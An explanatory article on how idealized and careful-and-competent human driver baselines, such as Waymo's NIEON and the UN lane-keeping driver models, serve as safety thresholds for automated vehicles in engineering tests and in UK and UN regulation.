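# Idealized human baselines as safety thresholds for deploying AI systems

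## What an idealized human baseline is

An idealized human baseline is a hypothetical human performer, free of lapses such as fatigue or distraction, against which people measure a machine. Developers and regulators need a baseline when they decide how well a machine must perform before it is used, for example before a company puts a driverless car on the road or a hospital lets software read its scans. The people who now do a job differ a great deal in how well they do it, and the same person may perform differently at nine in the morning than at the end of a night shift. Developers and regulators therefore have to specify which human they mean, and some have chosen an idealized one.

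The best-documented case comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo tests its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, against a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". *Benchmarking AV Safety*, the Waymo post that introduced it, says such a driver "simply does not exist in the human population". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) points out that every driver looks away now and then, to adjust a control or reach for something. The paper still defends the benchmark, on the grounds that being attentive and sober is what anyone can reasonably ask of a person at the wheel. Waymo used the comparison, among many other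 methods, to help judge whether its cars were ready to run without a human in the driver's seat in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco.

Waymo's idealized human driver, NIEON, looks through the windshield at the road ahead during the conflict and is neither sleepy nor intoxicated, but otherwise has ordinary human limits. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent model of this kind, whose driver still cannot see that a distant car is closing slowly and still needs 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals. Drivers with these limits still crash in some situations. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) tested NIEON in 16 simulated emergencies taken from real fatal crashes, and it avoided the collision in 10 of them, compared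 with 12 for the Waymo system. No driver could have a perfect record on real roads, since a driver stopped in a queue can do nothing about being hit from behind.

### Four comparators

A comparator is the human performance against which a system is measured. The lowest in common use is the population average, which for driving is the crashes of all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, divided by the miles they drove. Waymo's public claims mostly use it. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its taxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmarks, over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study by the Insurance Institute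 for Highway Safety, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. The 95% and 68% reductions need not conflict, because Waymo's figure covers only the most serious crashes. Still, "safer than average" evidently does not refer to a fixed margin, and Axios attributes the lack of a common yardstick to inconsistent reporting.

The careful and competent driver is the next step up the scale. UK law uses this driver as its comparator, as do United Nations rules, with small changes of wording. The UK government's *Self-driving vehicle safety ambition consultation* describes this driver as "safer than the average human driver", but it is hard to say how much safer. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues report in research for the UK's Department for Transport that the benchmark lacks a clear definition and that people understand it poorly.

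The idealized driver is an even higher standard than the careful driver because it never makes the mistakes that a careful driver makes a few times in a lifetime, such as glancing at the mirror at the wrong moment. In practice, the two labels are not always kept separate. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a model called ReD (Reference Driver), which builds on the same framework as NIEON, and describes it as "careful and competent", which is almost the legal phrase. Anyone judging a claim that a system outperforms a careful and competent driver should therefore check what the modeled driver can and cannot do.

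In fields where several experts can attempt the same task side by side, the baseline can be the best of their attempts. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, used this kind of baseline with 24 experienced researchers, who each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the relevant field before they began. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant, and the best attempt served as the baseline. Such a baseline is usually very demanding, but exactly how demanding depends on how many people take part and how much they differ.

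### Ways to construct the ideal

NIEON idealizes by taking the behavior of real drivers and removing the lapses. Another way is to combine several people into one. Each winning attempt in *TasteVal* was a real person's work, but a system that has to match the winner on every task is being compared with a composite researcher made from everyone's best performances. Expert panels are medicine's version of this. A third way is to write down a norm of conduct without using human performers at all. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical constraints that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, works this way. Scanlon and colleagues describe it as a set of boundary conditions that, if a car respects them, prevent it from starting a collision and keep it out of some that others start.

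These methods have different weaknesses. Modelers who remove lapses must decide how the lapse-free driver behaves, and they can inadvertently give that driver some hindsight. NIEON, for instance, tries swerving left, swerving right and braking in a straight line, then keeps whichever turns out best, which Kusano and colleagues acknowledge no real driver can do. With a composite, recruiting more people raises the baseline even if none of them is better than those already included. A written norm avoids both problems, but it reflects its writers' view of good driving and doesn't show how often people meet it.

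### One system, different verdicts

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A van pulls out of a side road into the path of a car. Engineers replay the moment 1,000 times in simulation, with small variations, and put different drivers in the car. Average drivers hit the van in 100 replays, 60 because the driver was drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, and 40 because even an alert human would have reacted too late. Careful and competent drivers are impaired or distracted less often. The automated system is never impaired or distracted, but it sometimes misjudges the van's speed.

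| Who is driving | Collisions after a lapse | Collisions despite full attention | Total | The system's result against this driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 60 | 40 | 100 | Wins |
| Careful and competent driver | 20 | 40 | 60 | Ties |
| Better of two average drivers | about 4 | 40 | about 44 | Loses |
| Idealized driver | 0 | 40 | 40 | Loses |
| Automated system | 0 | 60 | 60 | |

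The same 1,000 replays support three different conclusions, depending on the human baseline. The manufacturer can advertise 40% fewer collisions than the average driver. A regulator whose rule requires at least the safety of a careful and competent human can approve the system because it matches that baseline. A safety engineer who uses the idealized driver will report 50% more collisions than the benchmark and send the software back.

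In the row for two average drivers, a replay counts as a collision only if both drivers fail, so one driver's lapse leads to a collision only if the other driver lapses too. An alert driver would avoid a collision in 960 of the replays, and an average driver lapses in 60 of those. If lapses are independent, both drivers lapse in 960 × (60/960)², or about 4. Combining two average drivers therefore removes nearly all the collisions caused by lapses, which brings the result close to the idealized driver's. If the drivers also differ in skill, so that one brakes in time where the other doesn't, the pair can do better than the idealized driver.

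The same table shows why "never tired, never distracted" is an appealing bar for machines. Human error contributed to 88% of the collisions recorded on roads in Great Britain in 2020, according to the UK government, which also notes that automated vehicles don't tire, lose concentration or drive drunk. A machine has that advantage regardless of how well it drives. In the example, the system's whole lead over the average driver comes from the 60 lapses it cannot have, and that lead hides its 20 extra collisions from bad judgment. Removing the lapses from the human column limits the comparison to skill.

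Scanlon and colleagues encountered this problem in real crash data. Police had recorded many of the drivers in their fatal crashes as impaired, and others may have been drowsy or distracted with no record of it. Beating those drivers would have revealed little about how well the Waymo system brakes and swerves, so the team also compared the system with NIEON, a harder test. The average driver is still a useful comparator for some purposes. Somebody who wants to know whether a city will have fewer injuries next year needs to compare the system with the drivers it would replace, including the drunk ones.

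### Totals and single events

The city's injuries bear on positive risk balance, the requirement that a system cause less harm overall than its human comparator. An industry white paper, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarizes, interprets this as fewer crashes on average than an average human driver. Absence of unreasonable risk separately requires that no particular hazard remain at a level society would not accept, however low the overall harm. The white paper ties "unreasonable" to "valid societal moral concepts", which are much harder to measure than crashes. Scanlon and colleagues associate positive risk balance with a system's aggregate record and absence of unreasonable risk with single events or hazards, but acknowledge that the relationship between the two is unclear.

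A system can easily have fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall but more of a particular kind. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance and the system has 40 over the same distance. If the victim was a pedestrian who stepped out between parked cars in 5 of the human crashes and 12 of the system's, then the system has 60% fewer serious crashes but more than doubles the risk to those pedestrians.

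The reverse failure is less obvious. A conflict, in this field, is a situation in which a collision will follow unless someone takes urgent evasive action. Collision avoidance is that action, the hard braking or swerving at the last moment. Conflict avoidance is everything a driver does to keep the situation from arising: leaving a gap, obeying the speed limit, slowing when a car ahead inches out to turn. The number of collisions is then

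collisions = conflicts entered × share of conflicts not avoided.

Suppose a reference driver enters 10 conflicts over some distance and avoids a collision in 80% of them, which leaves 2 collisions. A system that follows too closely enters 25 conflicts over the same distance and avoids a collision in 90% of them, which leaves 2.5. The system crashes more often than the reference driver even though it responds better once a conflict starts.

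A test against NIEON would not catch this. In the study by Scanlon and colleagues, the modeled human enters the conflict with the automated system's speed and position, so a short following distance handicaps both equally. The scenarios in Waymo's test library are not weighted by how often they occur, and Kusano and colleagues say they are not trying to estimate a crash rate. Starting the comparison at the conflict can also understate the automated system's safety. According to Waymo, its system prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal collisions in earlier simulations of the Chandler crashes without an urgent maneuver, and the comparison gives it no credit for those. ReD can represent a driver who anticipates and avoids conflicts, which may partly address this limitation.

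Waymo requires both kinds of evidence. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a release. One compares the system with a behavioral benchmark such as NIEON in conflicts that other road users start. Another compares its predicted crash rate per million miles, at each level of severity, with a rate derived from human drivers. The paper calls the choice between aggregate and event-level measures a false one, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) similarly says that no single metric can evaluate safety. Even the event-level test aggregates some results. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to beat the model in every variation of every scenario, so they score groups of similar scenarios and set a minimum for each group. Good results in a group can still mask a bad one, but each group is much smaller than the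 whole record.

Regulators distinguish less sharply between avoiding unreasonable risk and matching a human driver. The UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver, as UN News (2026) reports. Older UN and EU rules merge the two requirements. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, found that both texts define "unreasonable" as an "overall level of risk" above that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, and that neither defines risk itself. Read literally, this definition limits total risk, whereas engineers use "unreasonable risk" to refer to a single hazard.

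## Choosing which human driver a safety rule names

Engineers can measure a system against any comparator, but they can't determine from crash data which one the law should use. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, took this view in their January 2022 joint report on automated vehicles. They wrote that a thing is safe if people judge its remaining risks acceptable. They concluded that elected ministers should make that judgment for automated vehicles, and that experts should interpret and apply it.

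### The Law Commissions' three options

The Commissions had asked the public and industry to choose among three safety standards for automated vehicles. In the Commissions' ranking, from most to least demanding, a vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Of 89 respondents, 24 preferred the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver, and 5 the driver who does not cause a fault accident. The other 38 wanted a variation or something else.

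Mobileye, which develops automated driving technology, supported the average driver as a realistic goal. It roughly estimated from American statistics that a human has one accident per 50,000 hours of driving. Somebody who drives an hour a day would take about 137 years to drive that many hours, so even the lowest of the three standards is hard to meet. Other developers feared that a higher standard would keep useful vehicles off the road. Supporters of the competent and careful driver standard replied that the public would expect more of a machine than a small improvement on the average driver.

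The few respondents who chose the driver without at-fault accidents liked that this standard seemed easier to quantify. ITS United Kingdom, a transport technology association, expected that courts would otherwise have to examine in detail what a competent and careful driver would achieve. But fault is an imperfect guide to safety, because a driver can be legally blameless and still hit a child who runs into the road, when a more watchful driver would have slowed down on seeing a ball roll out. CertiCAV, another respondent, suggested defining fault by a technical standard that a machine can verify. This option would then be a written rule of conduct, much like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

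Respondents also proposed adjustments to the three standards, and these differ a good deal in what an assessor would have to find out:

| Respondent | Proposed standard | What an assessor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bryan Reimer, MIT | 5% safer than humans at first, then another 5% every other year | Crash rates precise enough to reveal a 5% difference |
| Peter Whitfield, consultant | A set margin over the average driver, for example 20% | Crash rates precise enough to reveal that margin |
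| Institute of Highway Engineers | At least 75% fewer casualties per kilometer | Casualty rates for the same categories of road |
| Thatcham Research | A competent driver using the most advanced driver assistance available | Data on people who drive with those systems switched on |
| Cycling UK | Never driving in a way that would lose points in a driving test | An examiner's judgment |
| Transport for London | Safer than a competent and careful driver, and continually improving | A definition of that driver and a way to measure the margin |

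If each of Reimer's steps removed 5% of the remaining risk, a system would need more than fifty years to reach the 75% reduction that the highway engineers wanted from the start. Thatcham's proposed threshold also gets stricter over time, but without a timetable, because the human driver it uses for comparison gets safer whenever carmakers improve their driver assistance.

A rule-maker must also decide where the human drives and in what kind of vehicle. The Law Commissions reported the view that an automated bus should have to match other buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole, and that a system for motorways should have to match motorway driving. They wanted systems compared with British drivers because road deaths in some American states and EU countries are more than four times as high as in Britain. If that ratio holds per mile, a system 10% safer than the drivers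 in such a place could be 3.6 times as deadly as drivers in Britain.

The Commissions did not choose among the options, but recommended that Parliament require ministers to publish a measurable standard, including a comparison with the harm that human drivers cause in Great Britain. They expected regulators to use the standard mainly after deployment, when the vehicles would have a record to measure.

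### The British standard

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* leaves most of the standard to ministers. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard". When deciding whether a vehicle can do so, the Secretary of State for Transport must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Section 2 requires ministers to frame those principles with the aim of making the safety of authorized vehicles "equivalent to, or higher than" that of a careful and competent driver, and making road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without those vehicles.

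A system can meet one aim and fail the other. In the invented example of the van pulling out of a side road, average drivers had 100 collisions in 1,000 replays and careful and competent drivers had 60. A system with 80 collisions would improve on the drivers it replaced but fall short of the careful driver. A system with 60 would match the careful driver, but total collisions could still rise if cheap driverless taxis led people to travel more than 1.67 times the distance they used to drive.

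The words "or higher than" allowed ministers to require more than the standard of a careful and competent driver. An earlier government had proposed that standard, and 56% of respondents to its consultation agreed while 39% did not. Some critics wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet even this one.

In June 2026, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft principles, proposed setting the standard at "equivalent to". The Department expects this to improve road safety, citing Waymo's American record and research on insurance claims, while noting that the findings come from one operator. Those figures mostly compare Waymo's cars with the general driving population, so they are good evidence that an automated fleet can meet the Act's second aim but much weaker evidence that it can meet the first.

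The Department for Transport's main objection to a higher standard was that nobody could define one. It had asked for ideas in a 2025 call for evidence, which drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organizations. According to the summary published with the consultation, several respondents thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard. They thought it implied that the government accepted the current number of road deaths, and that it was too undemanding for machines that can detect more than people can. But when respondents described a driver who was better than careful and competent, they mentioned behaviors such as detecting hazards earlier and adapting to unexpected circumstances. The Department found that many of these behaviors also appeared in descriptions of the ordinary careful driver.

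The overlap is hardly surprising, because someone who lists the habits of a careful driver will describe that driver on a good day, and a better driver has the same habits but fails to follow them less often. To express that difference, a rule-maker needs a frequency or some other number. Respondents suggested one number. They said courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable time for a person to perceive a hazard and respond, and an automated vehicle could be required to do so faster. This would be easy to test, but it covers only one ability, and a car that reacts in half a second could still misjudge the speed of an oncoming van.

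The Department also considered international rules when it decided against a standard stricter than "equivalent to". The United Nations had drafted a regulation with the same comparator, and a stricter British standard would have placed extra requirements on developers. The Department expected these to slow authorization and delay the safety benefits. It did not estimate how long the delay would be, or how many collisions a stricter standard might prevent once vehicles met it.

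### Behaviors instead of a crash rate

Some people had suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance similar to that of the safest few percent. The Department for Transport decided against this for practical reasons. British trials will be too small for some years to give statistically significant results. Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble with their collision data, which makes local comparisons unreliable. The Secretary of State also has to decide before a fleet exists, when there is no collision rate to measure.

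The draft therefore defines careful and competent driving by behaviors that an assessor can test beforehand. Most of its ten principles come from five themes: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to the conditions. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt the framework its examiners already use to automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilots. The Department adds that a list of behaviors would help officials decide, after a crash, whether the vehicle drove acceptably and whether to impose a sanction.

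A driving test works for people partly because those who have some driving abilities tend to have the others. An examiner who watches a learner handle a dozen junctions can reasonably assume that the learner will handle the next one. That assumption is weaker for software. Respondents to the call for evidence warned the Department for Transport that automated vehicles vary less than people do, and so might be consistently wrong in a particular situation. They added that a machine can also have lapses in attention when it runs short of computing power, and may not recognize when it has misunderstood a scene.

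An assessor could easily miss such a fault. Suppose a system drives perfectly except in one situation that arises once in 100,000 miles. An assessor who observes 1,000 miles of ordinary driving has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a fleet that covers a million miles a week will meet it about ten times a week. Simulation and track tests can improve the assessor's odds, but only for situations that somebody thought to include. The Department reasons that vehicles with careful and competent behaviors will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That is plausible, but it remains an assumption until enough vehicles are on the road to check it. The Act provides for this check by requiring ministers to monitor the fleet against both aims and publish a report every year.

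The draft sets no crash rate, but it limits the human data that may support a safety claim. Under Principle 10, the data should come from comparable locations and circumstances and be sufficiently representative of "GB drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". A developer could not satisfy this principle by showing only that its cars crash less often than British drivers overall. Drivers who are never impaired or distracted and always obey the rules come close to an idealized human baseline, even though the Department says it is asking only for the careful and competent standard. The consultation itself notes that one operator's "ideal human driver", who does not get distracted or tired, may resemble a careful and competent driver under some definitions. The word "sufficiently" leaves open how thoroughly a developer must remove impaired, distracted or rule-breaking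 driving from its data.

Under Principle 6, automated vehicles should improve safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". According to figures Transport for London gave the Law Commissions, London recorded 3,147 deaths and serious injuries among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in 2019, and 575 among people in cars. At those levels, a technology that halved the casualties inside cars would lose the whole benefit if it raised the casualties outside them by a little over 9%. Many groups told the Commissions they wanted no increase in risk for any group of road users, but the draft's word "disproportionate" permits some increase, without specifying how much.

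The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the first statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it, and ministers cannot authorize any vehicle for automated use until it does.

### The United Nations comparator

The UN rules come in two forms because countries approve cars in different ways. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognize each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

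The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation 185 to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News reported that the rules would enter into force sooner, in roughly a month.

The regulation requires a system to match a competent and careful driver, but only "as a general concept". The manufacturer must also show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, mainly through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft global regulation contains general demands, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative performance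 requirements. Under the 1998 treaty, governments may set stricter rules.

Neither form of the rules therefore specifies how well a competent and careful driver drives. The UN is preparing guidance on this, which the United Kingdom has helped to shape. According to the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the UK proposed on 31 May 2026 that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a more detailed amendment. The amendment describes the competent and careful driver as a technology-neutral comparator, so the same standard applies whatever sensors or software a vehicle uses. A manufacturer may build a reference driver, assess behaviors as the UK proposes, or combine several approaches, and none is presumed better. If it uses data on a population of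 drivers, it must select, process and interpret the data appropriately.

This guidance is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the responsible working party sent it to the forum's November 2026 session for consideration, and that it may be adopted in March 2027.

Leaving the method open makes sense because traffic differs between countries and a fixed model of a driver covers only the situations its designers had in mind. The older UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes such models in an annex, but they cover a few highway scenarios and could not be used to judge a taxi at a crowded junction. But with an open method, two manufacturers can both claim to match a competent and careful driver and mean different things. If one models a driver who occasionally looks away and the other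 a driver who never does, the same system can pass the first comparison and fail the second, as in the van example. An approval authority that reads only the result will not know which driver was modelled.

According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority (RDW) is considering a more concrete comparator for assessing automated lane keeping. It would define a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training program for Dutch driving examiners. Such people exist, so an assessor can watch them drive. The admission standard is well above average but not superhuman. However, it is a standard of proficiency, and proficient drivers can still be tired. A system that drives as well as a would-be examiner during an assessment has matched that person's skill, but the assessment doesn't measure how often the person's attention fails in a year of ordinary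 driving.

China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's own regulation builds on the global draft with "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers may therefore have less freedom in China than under the UN text alone.

### The cost of waiting

Any rule-maker who raises the standard has to answer the objection that tired and drunk people will keep driving while developers try to meet it. The Law Commissions cite *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, for the argument that vehicles only 5 to 10% safer than human drivers would save lives at once and then save more as the technology improved. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders made the same case to the Commissions, warning of "needless casualties" if the first standard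 was too high.

Suppose human drivers in a country kill 1,000 people a year. A system that is ready today would kill 10% fewer if it did all the driving, and a system that will be ready in ten years would kill 50% fewer. If the country adopts today's system immediately and switches to the better one when it arrives, it saves 100 lives a year for ten years. Waiting for the better system therefore leads to 1,000 more deaths. The country gains nothing by waiting, because the better system arrives on the same date either way.

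The argument depends on that last condition. If experience on the road speeds up development, as the argument's supporters expect, waiting leads to even more deaths. But an early launch could also delay the better system, for instance if a series of shocking crashes turned the public against the technology. The better system would save 400 more lives a year than today's system, and the early launch saves 1,000 lives by year ten, so a delay of more than two and a half years would outweigh the gain. Nobody can predict such a delay with much confidence, and people who disagree about early deployment often disagree about how likely one is.

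The usual reply to the argument against delay is that it would justify deploying any system safer than the average driver. In the example, even a system that was only 1% safer would qualify, because it would save 10 lives a year. The standard would also depend on how badly people drive. In a country where drunk driving was common, the test would be easy, and if police then took more drunk drivers off the road, it would become harder for the same machines to pass.

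The Law Commissions raise a related problem about blame. Society does not accept deaths from drunk or dangerous driving as a normal cost of transport. In England and Wales, courts imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. If an automated vehicle only had to match the average human driver, it could occasionally drive like a drunk person, and regulators would have to treat the resulting crash as "an acceptable part of the enterprise". This is a serious objection for anyone who cares how people die as well as how many, but it will not persuade someone who wants only to minimize deaths, since automated vehicles would still kill fewer people than the drivers they replaced.

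The number of collisions an automated system prevents depends on which drivers it replaces, and a national average doesn't show this. In the van example, the system has 60 collisions, compared with 100 for average drivers and 40 for drivers who never lapse. It therefore prevents 40 collisions if it replaces a typical mix of drivers, but causes 20 more if it replaces sober, attentive professionals who never lapse. A robotaxi company that operates outside bars at midnight will probably replace more impaired drivers than one that carries commuters who used to take the bus.

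A small margin is also very hard to verify. The Commissions cite a RAND estimate that showing a 20% reduction in deaths, with 95% confidence, would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. That is more than 30 times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. The distance needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin, so showing a 5% reduction would take about 16 times as far, or some 140 billion miles. Less serious crashes are more common, so a reduction in them can be shown sooner, but they are an imperfect guide to deaths. If a regulator approves a system as "10% safer" based on an estimate that could be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction, the system might be 10% more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. A higher standard gives some protection against this mistake.

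The harm caused by delay is still a good reason not to demand perfection, and the Department for Transport uses it to justify not setting a standard above the careful and competent driver. It is a weaker reason to accept the average driver as the standard, because a system only slightly safer than that driver brings little benefit, and a regulator can't be sure the system is safer at all.

The Law Commissions also suggested people who are legally permitted to drive as a comparator between the two. A statistician would start with the harm that all human drivers cause and subtract the deaths and injuries caused by drivers who were unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or over the alcohol limit. The remaining drivers would still include people who are tired, looking at a phone or driving too fast. The Department's Principle 10 would exclude distraction and rule-breaking as well. A minister who finds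 "careful and competent" too vague could define it by specifying which crashes to remove from the human record. Removing drunk drivers would be fairly easy, because police can test for alcohol. Distraction and fatigue are harder to remove, since a driver who looked away for two seconds may leave no evidence and has a reason not to admit it.

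## Building a computer model of an attentive driver

A manufacturer can compare its system with a careful driver by using a reference driver model, a computer model that specifies when and how a particular kind of human driver would brake or swerve. The model's builders must decide which event starts the driver's response time, how long that time lasts, and what the driver then does. Four published models differ in these choices, and the differences can change whether a system passes. All four modeled drivers are idealized because they never have a lapse, although three are labeled "competent and careful" or something close to it.

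Two of the models come from an annex to *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The annex deals with three emergencies. In a cut-in, a car from the next lane moves in close ahead. In a cut-out, the car ahead suddenly changes lanes and reveals an obstacle. In a deceleration, the car ahead brakes hard. Engineers simulate each emergency with the modeled driver at the wheel. If that driver avoids the collision, it counts as preventable, and an automated system should avoid it too. With a slower modeled driver, fewer collisions count as preventable, although the drafters expected automated systems to prevent some that the modeled driver could not.

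In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) explain that this approach gives developers a clear target and authorities something they can easily check. The researchers, who work for the European Commission and wrote one of the two UN models, warn that one can tell little from such a requirement about how many accidents a system will prevent, and that arbitrary values could do harm.

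### UN model 1: a fixed delay, then hard braking

In a cut-in, model 1 starts timing the driver's response when the center of the other car moves more than 0.375 m from the center of its lane. Cars drift by smaller amounts in normal driving, so the modeled driver ignores movement inside this "wandering zone". The driver then needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, a total delay of 1.15 seconds.

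Even after that delay, the driver brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds, and never steers. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a 30 m gap that closes at 10 m/s gives 3 seconds. The driver's deceleration rises steadily over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², about three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity. The regulation sets a slightly higher limit, about 8.3 m/s², when another car has moved fully in front.

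The other two scenarios use the same delays and braking. In a cut-out, the delays start when the car ahead leaves the wandering zone. In the deceleration scenario, they start when the car ahead brakes harder than 5 m/s². In both, the modeled driver begins two seconds behind the car in front.

Even a model this simple can be interpreted in different ways. Under the regulation, the driver perceives a cut-in 0.4 seconds after the other car leaves the wandering zone, whatever its sideways speed. In Mattas and colleagues' own description of the model, the driver perceives it once the car has moved a further 0.72 m sideways. The two versions agree if the car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s. At 0.6 m/s, the car takes 1.2 seconds to cover the 0.72 m, so the driver responds 0.8 seconds later than under the regulation.

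It is also hard to tell which human drivers these numbers represent. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) points out that the regulation gives no source for them. Japan's carmakers have published some background, however. According to Mattas and colleagues, the developers estimated the parameters from extensive observations, and the wandering zone reflects real traffic data. The regulation describes the driver as an attentive human with driver assistance, so model 1 may not represent an unaided person.

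### UN model 2: braking in proportion to the risk

Model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, simulates a driver who brakes gently and early. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The closer the value is to 1, the harder the driver brakes. Mattas and colleagues built it because they thought model 1 left out people's ability to prevent an accident by driving defensively. They also wanted the model to show how difficult each scenario is, to help authorities choose which ones to test.

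In a cut-in, the driver first checks whether the paths will cross. The other car must be ahead, slower, and moving sideways toward the driver's lane. The driver also compares how long the other car will take to close the sideways distance with how long the driver's own car will take to get completely past it. The cut-in counts as a risk if the other car will arrive before the driver has passed, or within 0.1 seconds afterward. Model 2 has no wandering zone for cut-ins, so even a small drift can count as a risk.

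The driver then calculates two risk scores. The proactive score tests whether the driver could stop in time if the other car suddenly braked as hard as it could, which the model takes to be 7 m/s². With *v* for the driver's speed and *u* for the other car's, in meters per second, it uses two distances:

safe distance = 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 4) − *u*²/(2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 6) − *u*²/(2 × 7)

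The 0.75 is the driver's reaction time in seconds, 4 m/s² is comfortable braking, and 6 m/s² is the hardest this driver can brake. The model subtracts a 2 m margin from the actual gap and compares the result with the safe and unsafe distances. The score is 0 if the result is above the safe distance, 1 if it is below the unsafe distance, and varies linearly in between.

The critical score is instead calculated as if the other car holds its speed. For a driver who is neither braking nor accelerating, the safe distance is then 0.75(*v* − *u*) + (*v* − *u*)²/(2 × 4), and the unsafe distance uses the same formula with 6 in place of 4. While the critical score is 0, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² multiplied by the proactive score. When it rises above 0, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² plus up to 2 m/s², in proportion to the critical score. Braking begins 0.75 seconds after the driver identifies the risk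 and builds up at the same rate as in model 1.

Suppose a car cuts in at 15 m/s ahead of a driver doing 20 m/s. The table shows how hard each modeled driver would brake at different gaps once the delay has passed, assuming neither car has changed speed.

| Gap | Time to collision | Model 1 brakes at | Model 2 brakes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 12 s | 0 | 0 |
| 44 m | 8.8 s | 0 | about 2 m/s² |
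| 30 m | 6 s | 0 | 4 m/s² |
| 9 m | 1.8 s | 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| 5 m | 1 s | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

Model 2's driver starts to slow when the gap falls below about 53 m, while model 1's driver waits until it is under 10 m. Braking this early, model 2's driver would rarely get as close as the gaps in the last two rows. On a set of near-crashes, Olleja and colleagues found that model 1 generally braked later than the people involved and model 2 generally braked earlier.

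Mattas and colleagues developed the risk scores on real data and compared the finished model with highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. Those recordings show how drivers normally keep their distance but contain little evidence about what they do in an emergency.

### NIEON: a delay that depends on the conflict

Scanlon and colleagues criticize fixed reaction times because people respond faster when a danger develops faster. A driver may brake almost at once for a car that runs a red light, but take much longer to notice that the car ahead is slowing more than usual. It is also often unclear when to start timing a reaction. In a laboratory, the experimenter starts the timer when a light comes on, but on the road the evidence of danger may accumulate over several seconds.

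NIEON treats a driver's response as a change of belief. The driver starts with an expectation, for example that the car ahead will keep moving. Surprising evidence then builds up until the driver accepts an alternative, that the car is stopping. Human annotators mark when this evidence begins (the stimulus onset) and when it ends. A statistical model uses the time between the two, called the ramp-up time, to predict how long an attentive driver would take to respond. Waymo has built a library of scenarios that defines the expectation, the alternative, and the onset and end of the evidence for each type of conflict.

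Waymo fitted the timing model to crashes and near-crashes that instrumented cars recorded during ordinary driving. The modelers can choose which drivers to represent, such as those who had their eyes on the road when the conflict began. NIEON uses a point estimate from the fitted model, so it has one response time for each conflict and no variation between drivers.

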